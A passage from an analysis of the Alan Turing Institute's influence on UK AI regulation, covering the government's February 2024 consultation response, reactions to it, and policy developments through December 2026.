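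The white paper created no new legal requirements for companies, which made the risk of double compliance less immediate. A looser British system would not in itself force companies to comply twice, but they could have to if British regulators or customers began to insist on standards that conflicted with European ones. Ministers had anticipated some of this, and one of the central functions was to monitor how well British principles and standards matched those abroad, though this would not settle which test a company should use.

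The Institute made this argument in September but did not attribute it to the submission. It attributed only one request for international coordination to the submission, and that request concerned liability. Leslie had called for internationally aligned principles and standards in June, while the consultation was still open, but he was giving his own evidence.

Aligning UK and European standards would spare companies duplicate work, but it would also leave the UK less room to set its own requirements. If the standards differed, many British exporters would probably follow the European ones first, because those would be backed by law.

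## What the government adopted and what followed

The government replied to the consultation on 6 February 2024. It kept the white paper's main design, in which existing regulators apply five principles, with no immediate legislation. It added £10 million and initial guidance for regulators, a deadline for some of them to explain their plans, and its first thoughts on binding rules for companies that build the most capable models. The government adopted more of what the Institute had asked for where ministers could act without a new law.

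| Subject | What the Institute wanted | What the government decided in February 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Priority for putting the principles on a statutory footing | Continue without a duty and keep the question under review | Refused for the time being |
| Central coordination | A clear plan for a central function with expertise, independence and authority to resolve conflicts | A risk team inside DSIT, a steering committee with regulators, and initial guidance | Partly met |
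| Regulator capacity | Shared expertise and new funding, especially for smaller regulators | £10 million for skills and tools, but no pooled team of experts | Partly met |
| Standards | Standards for language models, and attention to the cost of diverging from the EU | More support for the AI Standards Hub and international standards, all voluntary | Partly met |
| Liability | Clearer liability along the supply chain, with international coordination | Further analysis, starting with developers of the most capable models | Not met, though the government accepted the problem |

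The request about liability is the only one that certainly comes from the submission. The points about funding and standards date from September 2023, after the consultation had closed.

### Coordination without a legal duty

The UK government acknowledged that most respondents agreed a statutory duty would give regulators a clearer mandate and still leave them flexibility. It still declined to introduce one, because it thought the voluntary arrangement offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was new. It would decide later, based partly on regulators' plans and a review of gaps in their powers. As in the white paper, ministers expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but set no date and kept the option of dropping it.

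About a third of respondents wanted more targeted laws, often to give regulators stronger powers to investigate. The promised review of powers was a step in that direction, but changing those powers would require legislation.

The government did more to address the Institute's concerns about coordination, supplying some of the detail that the Institute had found missing. DSIT had already recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across the economy and help identify those that fell between regulators' remits. The government would consult on a risk register during 2024 and set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators by the spring. DSIT's staff working on AI had grown from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced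 models.

The government did not answer the request for independence. The risk team's job included evaluating how well the government's own measures worked, which was the conflict of interest the Institute had warned about. The government also gave the steering committee no stated power to settle disputes between regulators. Regulators may have preferred this, since they told officials at round tables that the central function should not infringe their independence or contradict their existing mandates.

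The government published its initial guidance for regulators on the same day. Thomas and Krook, the Institute researchers who reviewed the response for the AI Standards Hub that week, found the guidance high-level. It consisted of considerations and questions for regulators, some of whom wanted clearer direction.

### Money, experts and regulators' plans

The £10 million was for research and practical tools, such as software for examining AI systems. The government had not yet decided how to distribute it, but meant it particularly for regulators with less expertise. PoliticsHome reported that the £100 million package that included this money came from existing funding.

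The sum was also small. Divided equally among the more than 95 regulators that Holden of techUK had counted, it would have given each about £105,000, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year. The government did not intend to divide it equally, and a few shared tools could be worth more than many small grants. But a one-off programme does little to help a regulator that needs permanent staff.

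The government dropped the pooled team of experts it had suggested in the white paper, although more than three quarters of those who answered the question had supported one. It said regulators needed tools and skills in their own fields, and support that respected their independence. The objection was reasonable, given the organisational weaknesses the Institute had found in 2022. The government also considered more flexible pay for specialists at regulators. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, promised better links between regulators and the AI research it pays for, including the Institute's.

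Ministers asked 14 regulators, including Ofcom, the ICO, the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. Each was to describe the AI risks in its field, its work on the principles, how its skills compared with its needs, and its plans for the next year. The comparison of skills and needs was potentially the most useful part because it would show publicly where capacity was weakest. The request went mostly to large or prominent bodies. Thomas and Krook pointed out that the government had set no timetable for the other regulators, which might therefore give AI a lower priority. These included many of the smaller regulators the Institute had been most worried about.

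### Liability and binding rules for developers

The government largely agreed with the Institute's diagnosis of the liability problem. It described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model. The model has learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Under equality law the accountancy firm would usually be responsible, though it has the least chance of finding or correcting the fault. The government thought this could harm people and discourage businesses from using AI.

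Most respondents doubted that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly, but they disagreed about who should bear it. The government concluded that there was no easy answer and continued its analysis, so in 2024 the law was no clearer for a company deciding whether to buy such a tool.

The analysis led to the biggest change in ministers' thinking. They accepted that regulating AI by its use might miss serious risks from highly capable general-purpose models, and that many regulators would struggle to enforce existing rules against their developers. They set out a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies that build these models. The requirements might cover disclosure about training data, risk management, corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias.

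It was difficult to decide which models to include. The government suggested considering both the computing power used to train a model and its results on tests of risky capabilities. Half of those who answered the question thought computing power was a poor basis for regulation. Officials agreed that it was imperfect. But computing power is one of the few things a developer knows in advance, and officials argued that some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do.

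Ministers did not commit to legislating. They would first have to conclude that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and that new rules would reduce the risks without unduly limiting innovation or competition. These conditions are sensible, but together they set a high bar, because it is hard to prove that companies will not keep voluntary promises until one of them has broken an important one.

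The government's response to several of the Institute's smaller points from September 2023 was similarly mixed. The Institute had asked for a voluntary system through which developers would share information with government, and the AI Safety Institute was to set up a similar one. It had also wanted sandboxes involving several regulators. Ministers instead funded a pilot service in which the four members of the DRCF would advise companies on complying with the rules but would not supervise tests of their products. Ministers also declined to add environmental sustainability to the principles because they thought existing commitments and laws already covered it.

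### Whether the Institute influenced the response

These overlaps do not show that the Institute caused any of the decisions, because ministers might well have made the same choices without its response. Nearly all respondents wanted the central functions, and many people had called for more money and skills for regulators.

The government reported opinions in aggregate, so it is difficult to trace an argument to whoever made it. In its summary, for example, "some" means between a tenth and a fifth of respondents. The number of responses also depends on what one counts. The government received 409 written responses (232 through an online survey and 177 by email). It removed 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, which left 359. Of these, 84 did not follow the consultation's questions, so officials used them for their arguments but not in the percentages. The 364 people who attended meetings are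 a separate group. The government also said it had heard from more than 545 different individuals and organisations, but did not explain how it reached that total.

The published list of respondents covers only the online survey, and the Institute is not among its 207 names. Ostmann stated that the Institute responded in writing, so it probably sent its submission by email.

Elsewhere, the government thanked the Institute for helping to organise round tables, named it as a partner in the AI Standards Hub, and cited its work on guidance about AI skills. It also reported that respondents had suggested the Institute, among others, as a body whose work could complement the central functions. But it did not attribute any decision to the Institute's submission.

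Ministers declined both the duty and the pooled team, although most respondents favoured them. They cited regulators' feedback as the reason for declining the pooled team. The Institute may therefore have had more influence by bringing regulators together than by submitting its own views. Regulators at its round table had stressed their need for money, and ministers then provided some. But officials were also meeting regulators directly and would have heard the same thing.

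The best evidence of the Institute's influence concerns its 2022 research, which Thomas and Krook wrote had informed the government's approach to regulators' capacity. They worked for the Institute, but the government had cited the study in the white paper. The Institute probably helped persuade ministers that regulators lacked capacity, but it is much less certain that it affected their response in 2024.

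Sanchez-Graells had described the Institute as closely linked to the policy's development. Such links make influence harder to detect, because when an adviser and a government have worked together for years, a view they share may have started with either. The new thinking about developers probably came more from the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the rapid spread of commercial models, and there is no evidence that the submission asked for it.

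### Reactions in February 2024

The government announced its response in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* (2024), which included approving comments from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon and others. Thomas and Krook disagreed with the headline because they thought the response filled in details of the existing approach and was not a "step-change on any key issues". They welcomed the money and the guidance as first steps, but said regulators would need more funding. They also wanted a precautionary approach to present risks while the government studied future ones.

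Cosmina Dorobantu welcomed the approach without these reservations in her comment to the Science Media Centre, and said she looked forward to working with regulators and the government. The two statements are compatible, because hers was a two-sentence reaction for journalists and the researchers' was a longer review. But someone who read only her comment would have thought the Institute more satisfied than its researchers were. The researchers' criticism is also a little more credible because it appeared on the website of a body that DSIT funds.

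The Ada Lovelace Institute was much more critical. It gave ministers credit for strengthening their approach, but in its statement Michael Birtwistle called the result "all eyes, no hands" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). He argued that the government could now watch for risks but had neither the powers nor the resources to prevent them. He compared the £10 million with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year that the UK spends on safety in other critical industries. He also objected that the plan still relied on the goodwill of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, and did nothing about the areas without a dedicated regulator.

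Birtwistle's phrase fits the decisions well. Almost everything the government added concerned monitoring, advice or coordination, and none of it gave a regulator a new power. His claim that only hard rules would make companies comply went beyond the evidence, since seven leading developers had published their safety policies before the November summit at the government's request. But publishing a policy is easy for a company, and is little evidence of whether it would delay a profitable product for safety's sake.

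He also warned that a law would take a year or more to pass once ministers proposed it, so waiting for proof of harm would leave a long gap. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that he expected no legal obligations on AI companies before the coming election, and thought a new government would bring the total delay to a couple of years.

Both Birtwistle and the Institute's researchers thought the funding was too small and wanted faster action on present risks. Birtwistle called for binding legislation as soon as possible, while Thomas and Krook reported the government's decision to wait without directly opposing it. Their response was noticeably softer than the Institute's position only months earlier, when it had asked for a statutory footing to be a priority.

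### From 2024 to December 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The previous government had been considering something similar, and Labour's promise shifted attention further from the duty on regulators. That duty would have applied to dozens of regulators and indirectly to ordinary uses of AI in shops, hospitals and offices, while the promised requirements would apply to a few developers.

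More than two years later, ministers had still not agreed on the details, so Rogoyski's estimate of a couple of years was optimistic. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), ministers wanted to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to establish common standards before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. The general duty on regulators has very probably not become law either.

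In September 2023 the Alan Turing Institute had recommended nearly the opposite order, arguing that domestic and international policy reinforce each other and that the UK would be better placed to promote its policies abroad if it had been proactive at home. There is also a case for the government's order, because most leading developers are foreign and a British law that they can avoid or ignore would achieve little. But other G20 members may reasonably ask why they should adopt safeguards that the UK has not yet imposed, and an agreement among such different countries could easily take years.

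The government has meanwhile sought some powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment piece critical of the move, described a clause that ministers added to their proposals for the bill in October. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, it could help with a problem Ostmann raised in 2023, that British regulators often cannot find out how a developer built its model. But it would give the power to the government, under a bill about security. It would not by itself help a regulator that suspects a recruitment tool of discrimination, and it would not put the five principles on a statutory footing.

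It is less clear what happened to the central function. In 2024 it was a team inside DSIT. But the government published the AI minister's October 2026 speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Responsibility for AI has apparently moved, and the risk team may have moved with it or changed its role. Disruption of this kind had led techUK's members to ask for an independent body.

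It is also unclear how much the £10 million achieved, or whether much of it reached the smaller regulators. The regulators published their plans around the spring 2024 deadline, but the plans do not show that a small regulator can now examine a company's model. The UK has not broadly overhauled its liability rules, and without a dedicated AI law, most AI standards remain voluntary.

The Institute's position weakened in these years. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, pressed it to focus on defence and national security and said its funding could be reviewed. Staff complained to the Charity Commission about its leadership that summer, and in September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced she would step down.

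This also affected the policy, because the government had counted on publicly funded researchers, including the Institute's, to support regulators. In 2024 Thomas and Krook had promised further work on standards and governance, including the self-assessment tool for regulators. A greater focus on defence does not rule out such work, but it gives the Institute less reason to fund it. It is uncertain how much the Institute still helps civilian regulators. Losing that help would most affect the smaller ones, which are least able to afford their own experts.
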